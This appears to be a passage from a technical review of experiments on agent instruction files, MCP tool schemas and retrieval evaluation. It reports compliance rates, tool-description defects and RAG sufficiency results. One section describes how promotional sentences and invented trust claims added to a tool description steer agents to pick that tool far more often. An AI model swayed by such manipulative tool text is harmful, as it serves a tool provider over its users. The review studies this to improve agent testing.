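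Some instructions can save time. The instruction file for one of Khatri's projects warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.67 times without it, and the average attempt shortened from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this after the fact on five tasks, so the result needs repeating, but it is plausible that the warning led the agent to run the full suite less often.

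*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result, based on 679 rule files from GitHub and over 5,000 trials. Expert rules raised success by 13.8 points, and so did random ones. In their data, every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, such as not refactoring unrelated code, and every rule that harmed was a positive directive. The 13.8-point gain is not comparable with the 2.4 points from CTXBENCH, because Zhang and colleagues measured it on a "discriminative subset" of SWE-bench Verified, not on all its tasks. If random rules work as well as expert ones, the gain cannot come from good advice about the project.

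### Removing one instruction at a time

An experiment that removes one part of a prompt at a time can show which parts matter, unlike an experiment on a whole file. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) removed single blocks from the Claude Code prompt that Arbiter had examined by reading. Of the 56 blocks, 22 could be removed without breaking the tools or the security rules. Mason wrote a probe for each of these, a user message that tests whether the model obeys the block, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1 answered every probe three times for each language of the prompt (English, Mandarin, French and Spanish).

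One probe relates to the TodoWrite contradiction, which Mason had earlier rated as guaranteed to cause incorrect behaviour. With the English prompt, Haiku scored 1.00 on keeping the task list out of commits, and Gemini scored 0.00. The scores were reversed with the Mandarin prompt, so the text alone did not guarantee either outcome.

For Haiku, removing any one block from the English prompt lowered the average score over all probes, while removing a block from the Spanish prompt usually raised it. Removing the rule against giving time estimates, for example, lowered the average by 0.14 in English and raised it by 0.08 in Spanish. Mason's main conclusion is that the instructions support one another in English and compete in Spanish, because commands carry a different social force in the two languages.

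The design is too weak to support a strong conclusion about differences between the languages. All the removals in a language are compared with the same baseline, the score of the complete prompt, which is based on three answers per probe. If the English baseline was high by chance, every removal would look harmful, and if the Spanish baseline was low by chance, removals would look helpful. Mason did not test whether the difference between the languages exceeds chance. Nobody checked the machine translations, and the models graded some of their own answers (7 of the 22 probes in one passage of the paper, 18 in another).

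In a more useful experiment on rewording, Mason replaced the commit rule, a conditional command, with a list of settings such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". The variance of the rule's scores across languages fell by 81%, and Haiku's Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. None of 21 unchanged probes shifted as much (p = 0.045, the lowest value possible with 21 controls). The list may work because it no longer gives orders, as Mason believes, or because it is easier to parse.

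### Many rules at once

Agents usually have several rules to follow. If an agent follows each rule with probability p and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, it follows all of ten rules in only 60% of runs, even if the rules don't interfere with one another. Rules also differ in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), when GPT-4o was given a single instruction, it avoided commas every time but met a requirement on the number of sentences only 73% of the time.

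Rules get harder to follow as they accumulate. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The best models' performance held steady up to a threshold and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 or 38 word-replacement rules at 95% accuracy. That model is old and the text was meaningless, so the result is weak evidence of how many rules in a project file a model can follow today.

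In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under more realistic conditions. They gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the system prompt, project file, tool descriptions, skill descriptions and user's request. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules that could be scored, GPT-5.5 83.1%, and the lowest-scoring model 72.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an LLM judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with only 62.1% of a sample of 116. The study also cannot show how much the number of rules contributed to the failures, because every task had a similar number.

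Making an instruction file longer may matter less when the added text makes no extra demands on the agent. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with the comment `// @tracked` and varied the instruction file containing that rule over 1,650 sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Compliance was 60.0% with a file of 25 lines and 64.0% with one of 500. Moving the rule within the file or spreading the text over several files made no detectable difference. The odds of compliance did fall, by an average of 5.6%, with each additional function the agent wrote. McMillan found this decline only during the analysis, and it was absent from one of the three longer tasks. If it is real, a short test will overstate how well an agent follows a rule in a long session.

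### Conflicting instructions

McMillan also added a contradictory instruction in a second file, telling the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. The agent may have treated the specific rule as an exception to the general one. The TodoWrite conflict would be harmless if the agent read it the same way.

Other agents may resolve a conflict differently. Dhuri (2026) found this by accident in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, using some of the most recent models in any of these experiments. Dhuri gave four agents small web applications to extend, with and without a 278-word rules file. One rule required any operation that a client might retry to demand a key identifying the request, so that a repeated payment would take effect only once. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. The hidden tests never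 included a key in their requests.

Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with DeepSeek mostly followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol required the key, and its pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed everything with a neutral file of similar length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. The file also said to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so I would not call this a failure of the agent. Each combination ran only once, on 12 applications for Codex CLI. Still, the conflict caused failures even with a newer model, and a careful reader of the file could have removed it by naming the operations that need a key.

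Instructions can also conflict with a project's existing code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects whose instruction file asked for one convention while the code used another. They tested Claude Code and Codex CLI in 320 runs, half of them with a sentence added to the user's own instruction file giving existing code precedence. Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated project file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code, and the test pass rate rose from 89.4% to 100%. Xu and Wu suggest that models rank the file above the code because they receive the file as an instruction and the code as tool output.

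Huang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on conflicts between sources of instructions, using nine older models and four pairs of incompatible rules. They swapped the rules between sources so that neither source always had the easier one. System prompts, project files and user requests tied for the highest priority, with an average rank of 2.22 out of 5. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78 and skill descriptions last at 4.56. Only six of the nine models showed this order individually, and four pairs of rules is a small sample. Still, on this evidence, a shop whose agent serves the public cannot assume that its system prompt will prevail over a customer's request. The experiment needs repeating with current models and with rules that protect something.

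### What task success leaves out

The tests in CTXBENCH check whether the program works, but not whether the agent followed the project's conventions, which may be the reason a file exists. McMillan's instruction to write a comment is an extreme case. Without it, the agents never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions; with it, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in roughly two thirds. A benchmark that only tests whether code works would show no benefit from this instruction, although it changed behaviour more than any file in the comparisons above changed the success rate.

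A test of compliance needs a comparison run without the rule, because an agent may do what the rule asks by default. Huang and colleagues withheld rules to find out what models did unprompted, then separately scored the rules that went against those habits. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on these rules. Dhuri tested a file that prohibited several common security and accounting bugs, but the agents wrote none of the bugs that Dhuri's checkers looked for, with or without the file. The experiment therefore could not show whether the prohibitions work.

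Even a rule that changes behaviour may not change it often enough. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 67.0% with the rules in the prompt alone and 88.3% with the checks. A rate of 67% may be adequate for a preferred comment style, but even 88.3% is too low for a ban on deleting customer data.

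## Tool schemas: counts of defects and experiments that rewrite them

A model receives a tool's schema but not the code behind it. If the schema is wrong or vague, the model has no other information about how the tool works until a call returns a result.

### Three ways a tool call goes wrong

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define two ways that tool selection can fail. In a missed invocation, a suitable tool exists but the model calls none. The refund agent might tell a customer that it cannot pay refunds, because the description of `issue_refund` mentions only "order adjustments". In an erroneous selection, the model calls the wrong tool, such as one that issues store credit.

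The model can also choose the right tool and give it the wrong arguments. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a real tool that fetches stock prices from Yahoo Finance. Its description told the model to use either `period` or "start and end", but defined no parameter for a start or end date and gave no date format. In the paper's scenario, users ask about prices around last March and the model sets `period` to several years. The tool works, but it returns far more data than the question needs, and the model has to read it all.

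A modified copy of the server defines `start_date` and `end_date` and gives their format, so the model can request a single month. Hasan and colleagues use this as an illustration and report no measurements. The copy also drops `period`, so it changes the tool's interface as well as the wording.

### How common are the defects?

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that earlier studies had used. Companies such as GitHub and PayPal maintain 23 of the servers, and volunteers maintain the rest. Three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) scored each tool's description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, which the researchers drew from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources. An average below 3 counts as a smell.

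| What the models scored | Tools with an average below 3 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 89.8% |
| Guidance on when and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Explanation of the parameters | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | 79.1% |
| Examples | 77.9% |
| Purpose | 56.0% |

Altogether, 97.1% of the tools had at least one smell. The companies' servers were no better than the volunteers'. For example, PayPal's full description of its tool for creating invoices is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

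These figures depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. Three models scored the purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search` at 3, 2 and 3. A 3 counts as adequate, but the average of 2.7 puts the tool among the 56% with an unclear purpose. Many of the smells are also just omissions, as in the skill files that Hong and colleagues examined.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 10,831 servers in March 2025. They had GPT-4o mini compare descriptions with code and sorted the problems it found into 18 smells. The most common, with 7,894 cases (73%), was a tool name that other servers also use, which does harm only if an agent connects to two servers that share the name. The 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning are more worrying, because they could directly cause wrong arguments. These counts are rough, because the paper does not report how often GPT-4o mini's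 labels were right.

### Rewriting the descriptions

To find out whether the smells matter, Hasan and colleagues rewrote the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains. They first called each tool at least twice, once with a request that should succeed and once with one that should fail, to learn its real limits. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote new descriptions from the old text, the scoring criteria and the records of these calls. The median scores rose from between 1 and 2 to almost 5, which is no surprise, since the same criteria guided the rewriting and GPT-4.1 mini was also one of the judges. The agents' results are more informative:

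| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The paper's main figures are median increases across these four models of 5.85 percentage points in success and 67.46% in the number of steps. Qwen3-Next, however, needed about a quarter fewer steps.

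Hasan and colleagues also report that rewriting made performance worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain (16.67%). The evidence of harm is weaker than that percentage suggests. In three of the four, the loss was a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 fell from 15 to 10 correct answers on 55 web-search tasks, but the researchers had switched to a different search server for their own runs, which could explain the drop.

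The gains also need caution because Hasan and colleagues ran both the original and rewritten descriptions only on Qwen3-Next. For the other models, they took the original scores from the benchmark's own paper. GLM-4.5 also could not run one domain with the rewritten descriptions, so its two totals cover different tasks. Qwen3-Next completed 49 tasks with the rewritten descriptions, up from 36 with the originals (p = 0.02). Because this model has a shorter context window, its rewritten descriptions included only the purpose, guidance and limitations. The study's best-supported result is therefore that a partial rewrite helped one model complete more tasks without taking more steps.

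Microsoft's survey of MCP servers, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, mentions a more favourable result from Anthropic, in which an agent tried out defective tools and rewrote their descriptions, cutting task completion time by 40%. Anthropic's agent worked on tools with known problems, while Hasan and colleagues expanded every description, so it makes sense that the first approach saved time and the second often cost more.

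### Which parts of a description matter?

Hasan and colleagues also ran the agents with only some parts of the rewritten descriptions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Parts included | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
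| All new parts | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| All except examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and guidance | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

They conclude that no combination is best everywhere, and that developers can leave out the examples without a significant loss. The domains have too few tasks to support either conclusion firmly. In code repositories and 3D design, the best new combination beats the full rewrite by one task. Leaving out the examples lowered scores by 4 points in navigation and 5 in web search, and a test on a few dozen tasks could easily miss a real effect of that size.

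The new guidance for the stock-price tool told the model to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. A model could not guess this, and it affects every request for a particular date. The new section on limitations was less helpful, because it mentioned a contradiction that "requires disambiguation" without resolving it. Hasan and colleagues suggest that such sentences explain why GPT-4.1 did better in finance with the guidance alone.

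### What a selection rate measures

Wang and colleagues tested descriptions differently, by counting how often a model selects a tool. For ten kinds of server, they generated descriptions that were good or poor in one respect and left the code unchanged. They then gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests for each kind of server, ranging from "Read file." to detailed requests with a full file path. The tools had random identifiers, so the model could not use their names as clues.

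| Respect | Selected when good | Selected when poor | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool does and when to call it | 17.8% | 6.2% | +11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | +8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | +5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | +1.5 |

The rates are low, probably because all eight descriptions competed for each request. A clear statement of purpose made the most difference when the request was short (+14.2 points). Completeness mattered more when the request was detailed.

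GPT-4o mini could not see the code, so it could not tell whether a description was accurate. The result for accuracy must therefore reflect some other feature of the text, perhaps more precise details about the parameters. A false description with equally precise details might have done just as well.

In a second experiment, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job and improved one server's description in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The paper does not report how often GPT-4o mini chose the same servers before the improvement, which would be the proper baseline because models do not choose at random, even between identical tools.

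In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two copies of the same tool with the same description. The model correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. To cancel out this preference, they ran every later test with the tools in both orders.

They then added a sentence to one copy's description, calling the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and saying that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed a similar preference. With five more edits, including invented claims that OpenAI and over 100,000 users trusted the tool, the ratio exceeded eleven to one for both models. A later version of the paper, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs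 are Unreliable*, extends the comparison from 10 models to 17.

The edits did not improve the tool or benefit users. GPT-4.1 handled 81.0% of requests correctly with two identical descriptions and 78.9% after the added sentence. The 72% in the experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't show better performance either, because any of the five servers could have done the job. A high selection rate helps a developer who wants more people to use a server, but a team building an agent needs to know whether the agent completes more tasks.

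Selection rates are more useful when the tools differ in quality. A tester can offer the model one tool that can do the job and one that cannot, and count how often it picks the first. The test should include exaggerated descriptions of the second tool, since a provider may overstate what its tool can do, either in good faith or to mislead the agent.

### Comparing the description with what the tool does

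A tool's description can be clear and complete but false. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers for such descriptions. A program gathered the code behind each tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the description matched it.

The wording of the question strongly affected the results. When asked whether description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the real mismatches in a human-labelled sample. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them, but 21% of its reports were false alarms. The final checker uses both questions, plus a third prompt to settle disagreements.

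It flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 11.3% of tools had no description. In about a third of the mismatches, the description claimed more than the code could do. Developers should fix these descriptions first, as with the skill files that Fan and colleagues tested. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out an effect of the tool, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. In one mismatch, the description offered weather forecasts, but the code looked up exchange rates.

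The true number of mismatches is probably higher. Shi and colleagues report that the checker finds 97.5% of them, but they calculated this from 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools, and the full collection has about eight unflagged tools for every flagged one. People found mismatches in 5 of the 200 unflagged tools. At that rate, the checker missed about 380 mismatches in the full collection and found 83%. About 13% of the tools with a description would then have a mismatch.

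Reading a tool's code does not show how it behaves when it runs, especially if it depends on an outside service. Microsoft researchers launched 1,470 MCP servers and had GPT-4.1 plan at least one call to every tool. Many servers required authorisation, which limited the tests. Most of the tools that worked returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than GPT-5's context window holds. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) provides a similar open-source checker, mcp-probe, and reports its results for 400 randomly drawn servers.

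Microsoft also found that tools often fail without setting MCP's error flag. GPT-4.1 examined 5,983 results without the flag and judged that 3,536 of them described errors. The missing authorisation may have caused many of these failures, but the servers should still have set the flag. Some of the messages were also useless. One search tool returned only "error: job", and another returned an instruction to retry with "0 or fewer IDs".

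An agent can correct its call if an error message identifies the mistake, but without one it may not notice the problem. One stock-price tool returns an empty result when the start and end dates are the same, so an agent could conclude that no prices exist for that day. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan planted faults in tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

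### Validating calls and detecting changes

The harness can catch some wrong calls before the tool runs. In schema validation, a program checks that the tool exists, that the call includes every required parameter, and that each value has the right type. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested whether a model can use the resulting error messages to repair its calls. They took 300 requests from the DICE-BENCH benchmark and 200 from the BFCL benchmark, and altered the tool schemas to imitate changes developers make after release. The table gives the percentage of correct calls by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

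| Second attempt | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| Same prompt again | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| Specific validation errors | 81.3 | 79.5 |

Specific error messages helped far more than a second attempt alone, which helped very little. The last method also restricted the model to the tool it had already chosen, which may explain some of the improvement. GPT-4o mini had less to gain because the altered schemas lowered its BFCL score only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Repair raised it to 86.0%.

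Validation cannot detect a wrong value of the right type. With the altered schemas, 22 of Qwen3.5-9B's 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of its 84 on BFCL passed validation. The refund agent's 80-cent payment would pass too, because 80 is a valid number. Catching it requires a guardrail that compares the amount with the order.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested each kind of alteration separately on DICE-BENCH. Outdated examples in the description lowered the score by 1.3 points, renamed parameters by 0.7, and an added tool with a similar description by 4.7. Every request in this set originally came with a single tool, so the added tool meant the model had to choose between two.

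The renamed parameters may have done little harm because the model read the new names before each call. An agent that relies on saved notes lacks this advantage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that stored patterns of tool use become invalid when an interface changes, and that few systems track versions or validate them.

The simplest way to detect changes is to save the list of tools and compare it with the current one at the start of each session. MCP servers can change their lists at any time, although only 226 of the 1,470 in Microsoft's survey declare that they may do so. Comparing the lists won't reveal a change made only in the code. If the payment company switched `issue_refund` from cents to dollars without changing the schema, an agent that still passed 8000 for an $80 refund would pay out $8,000. To catch this, the shop would have to repeat a fixed set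 of calls in a test account and compare the results with earlier ones.

### Large collections of tools

Tools that work well alone can interfere with one another. Microsoft calls this tool-space interference and gives the example of an agent that can reach GitHub through a web browser, the command line or an MCP server. If the agent switches to another branch of the project in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the agent may lose track of which version it is editing. Testing each tool separately would not reveal the problem.

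Shared names are easier to detect. Microsoft found 775 tools that had the same name as another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. OpenAI's software for building agents reports an error when two names clash, while Claude Code prevents this by adding a prefix to each name. Prefixes do not help the model choose between `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search`, which may do nearly the same thing.

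The number of tools also matters. OpenAI recommends fewer than 20 at a time. Most servers in Microsoft's survey have four or fewer, but the largest has 256. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models chose the right tool about 10 percentage points less often from a list of 100 than from a list of 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. Newer models may cope better with long lists.

Many agents therefore search a catalogue and load only the tools that seem relevant. This adds another cause of missed invocations, because the model cannot call a tool that the search did not return. Searching also gets harder as the catalogue grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested several methods with Qwen3-4B, a small model. The F1 score of a standard search fell from 0.496 with 4,000 tools to 0.415 with 8,000, and that of a trained search agent fell from 0.696 to 0.639. All the methods scored lower still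 with 16,000.

A search can also score well just by returning a lot of tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) considers an agent with 58 tools, of which about four are relevant to a given task. If a search returns K of N tools at random and R are relevant, the chance that it returns at least one relevant tool is

P = 1 − C(N − R, K)/C(N, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With N = 58, R = 4 and K = 20, P is about 83%. A search program that finds a relevant tool 85% of the time under these conditions has hardly beaten a random draw. The paper also reports that models became 10 to 16 points less accurate when they received 100 items instead of 10, although the search itself succeeded almost every time.

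Most benchmarks do not test how many tools an agent should see, according to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026). A team can test this on its own catalogue by varying the number of tools, measuring completed tasks, and reporting the random rate beside the search score. It could also repeat the test with rewritten tool descriptions, since the search program often reads the same text as the model. Hasan and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how better descriptions affect tool search.

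## Retrieved documents: tests of the search step and of what the model does with the results

The refund agent could quote the wrong return period for any of four reasons. The shop's collection may lack the right page, the search program may have missed that page, the passages the program returned may leave out something the answer needs, or the model may have misused the passages. Each fault needs a different fix, so it helps to test for them separately.

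| Question | How to check | Where the fault lies if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the needed passage in the collection? | Look for it by hand, or against a list of pages that should be there | The collection: a page is missing or out of date |
| Did the search find it? | Compare the results with passages that people have marked as relevant | The query, the index or the search settings |
| Were the results sufficient to answer? | Read only the question and the results, and ask whether they settle it | Too few results, or passages cut short |
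| Did the model use them faithfully? | Check each claim in the answer against the results | The model or its instructions |

The checks work best in this order because improving the search program doesn't help if nobody has written the page, and a better model still can't quote a passage it never received.

### Precision, recall and an outdated page

A passage is relevant if it helps to answer the question. Two standard scores count relevant passages:

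precision = relevant passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

recall = relevant passages retrieved / all relevant passages in the collection

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return headphones. Three passages in the collection are relevant: the 30-day limit, the rule that the period starts on delivery, and a longer limit for gifts bought in December. The search returns five passages. Two are relevant (the 30-day limit and the starting point), and the other three are about delivery charges, warranties and gift cards. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/3, or 67%.

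Neither number measures whether the results are sufficient, meaning that they contain everything the agent needs to give a definite answer. These results are sufficient for a customer who bought the headphones in July, but not for one who received them as a Christmas present, although the scores are the same for both. An answer is faithful if every claim in it follows from the results.

Now suppose the passage with the limit comes from last year's page, which allowed 60 days. It is still about the return period, so it still counts as relevant, and precision and recall stay at 40% and 67%. The results still look sufficient because they support a definite answer, and an agent that replies "60 days from delivery" is fully faithful to them. All four scores stay the same even though the answer is wrong.

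The shop could catch this by recording when each page was valid. If the current page is in the collection but the search returned the old one, counting the old page as irrelevant lowers precision to 20% and recall to 33%. If the current page is not in the collection, only a comparison with the shop's real policy will reveal the problem.

Vendors use these terms inconsistently. Splunk's documentation page *Context relevance* uses "context relevance" to mean sufficiency and calls faithfulness "context adherence". It also gives sensible advice on combining scores. If the results are sufficient but imprecise, it recommends filtering them or returning fewer. If they are precise but insufficient, it recommends returning more or drawing on other sources.

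LLM judges often compute such scores, but not always reliably. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) excluded one widely available recall score from its analysis because it was unreliable with GPT-5.1 as the judge. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found large differences between tools. One tool's recall score correlated at almost 0.7 with human ratings of the answers, while another tool's non-LLM scores barely tracked true recall.

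### When the results cannot answer the question

The most detailed work on sufficiency is *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The rater does not need to know the correct answer, so a running system can apply the test to new questions. But a context with a wrong answer can also count as sufficient, as last year's returns page did.

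Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give an example of a relevant but insufficient passage. Their example question is which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and what causes it is closely related to the question but does not name the laboratory.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs, chosen to be difficult. The labellers judged the context sufficient to answer the question in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. A simple program that searched the text for the known correct answer matched 81%. The researchers then tested five models on the same 115 cases.

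| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Correct, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

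With insufficient context, every model abstained at least half the time, but answered wrongly in 15% to 40% of cases. The differences between models are uncertain, because each of the 52 cases changes a model's rate by almost two percentage points. The paper also states that models without sufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain. That finding comes from larger sets of questions labelled by Gemini, some of which require the model to combine several facts. In the 52 cases with human labels, models abstained more often than they answered wrongly, so the balance depends on the questions.

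Retrieval may make models less willing to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The gap between these figures overstates the effect, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the documents were insufficient, which are probably harder. Comparing results on the same questions is fairer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of them without documents and 52% with documents, though some of the additional answers were correct.

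Making the agent refuse whenever the results are insufficient would block many correct answers. On the larger sets of questions, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes they knew the answer from training or guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, and sometimes the sufficiency label was wrong. Joren and colleagues therefore combined that label with the model's confidence in its own answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10%. A shop might still prefer the stricter rule for refunds, to avoid paying out money on a lucky guess about its policy.

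All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. Newer agents can also search again when results are insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a separate check lists missing information and requests another search for it. The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four collections. Google compared it with a system that searches once, but did not report results for the same agent without the check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the check.

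### Keeping the agent and changing the search program

A substitution test of the search step needs a fixed collection, because results from the live web change from day to day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds one from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to be hard to answer by browsing. OpenAI's o3 model looked for pages that support each answer, and 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking them. The remaining 830 questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The full collection has 100,195 documents, including many misleading near-matches. Because every needed document is known to be in the collection, a failure must come from the search or the model.

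The researchers gave each model the same search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The tool used either BM25, a standard keyword search, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares texts by meaning. Recall here is the share of evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point in its run.

| Model | Correct, keyword search | Correct, embedding search | Recall, keyword search | Recall, embedding search |
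|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

Changing only the search program raised accuracy by 7 to 21 points for these models. The test had 830 questions, so gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches with the better program, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2.

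Within each column, the search program stays the same and the model changes. Accuracy varies much more between models than between search programs. With the embedding search, it ranges from 10.4% to 70.1%. Most of this variation probably reflects how well the models search, not how well they read. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence documents without a search, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. The gap between these two models was 10 points in this test, compared with 25 points when they had to search. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions in its prompt to use the search tool.

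Giving the model the right documents directly is an easy test for any team to copy. If the refund agent still fails with the correct policy page in its context, a better search program will not fix that failure.

### How fair was the keyword search?

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) shows that much of keyword search's disadvantage in the comparison above came from poor settings. BM25 has one setting for how much credit a document earns for repeating a query word, and another for how strongly to correct for document length. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in BrowseComp-Plus average over 5,000 words.

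On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing these two values raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The tuning used questions from the same benchmark, so the gain on a new collection might be smaller, but 18 points is about three standard errors. With the new settings and a different set of tools, GPT-5 reached 74.6% with keyword search. In the original experiment, it had reached 73.0% with embedding search and 58.3% with keyword search. (These two figures are 2 to 3 points higher than in the table because Hsu and colleagues graded the same runs with a different LLM judge.)

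The new tools account for part of this improvement, so it does not prove that the two kinds of search are equally good. But a team that replaces a badly configured search program may credit the new method for a gain the team would also have seen by changing two numbers in a settings file.

### Did better retrieval scores predict better answers?

For a single agent, they did. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, ran eight search set-ups on BrowseComp-Plus with each of three agents. These are the results for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model trained for research tasks:

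| Search set-up | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter with its own embedding search | 40.2% | 31.1% |
| BM25 | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Agentic-R | 47.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 59.9% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 61.8% | 50.7% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 63.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with an LLM reordering the results | 68.4% | 55.7% |
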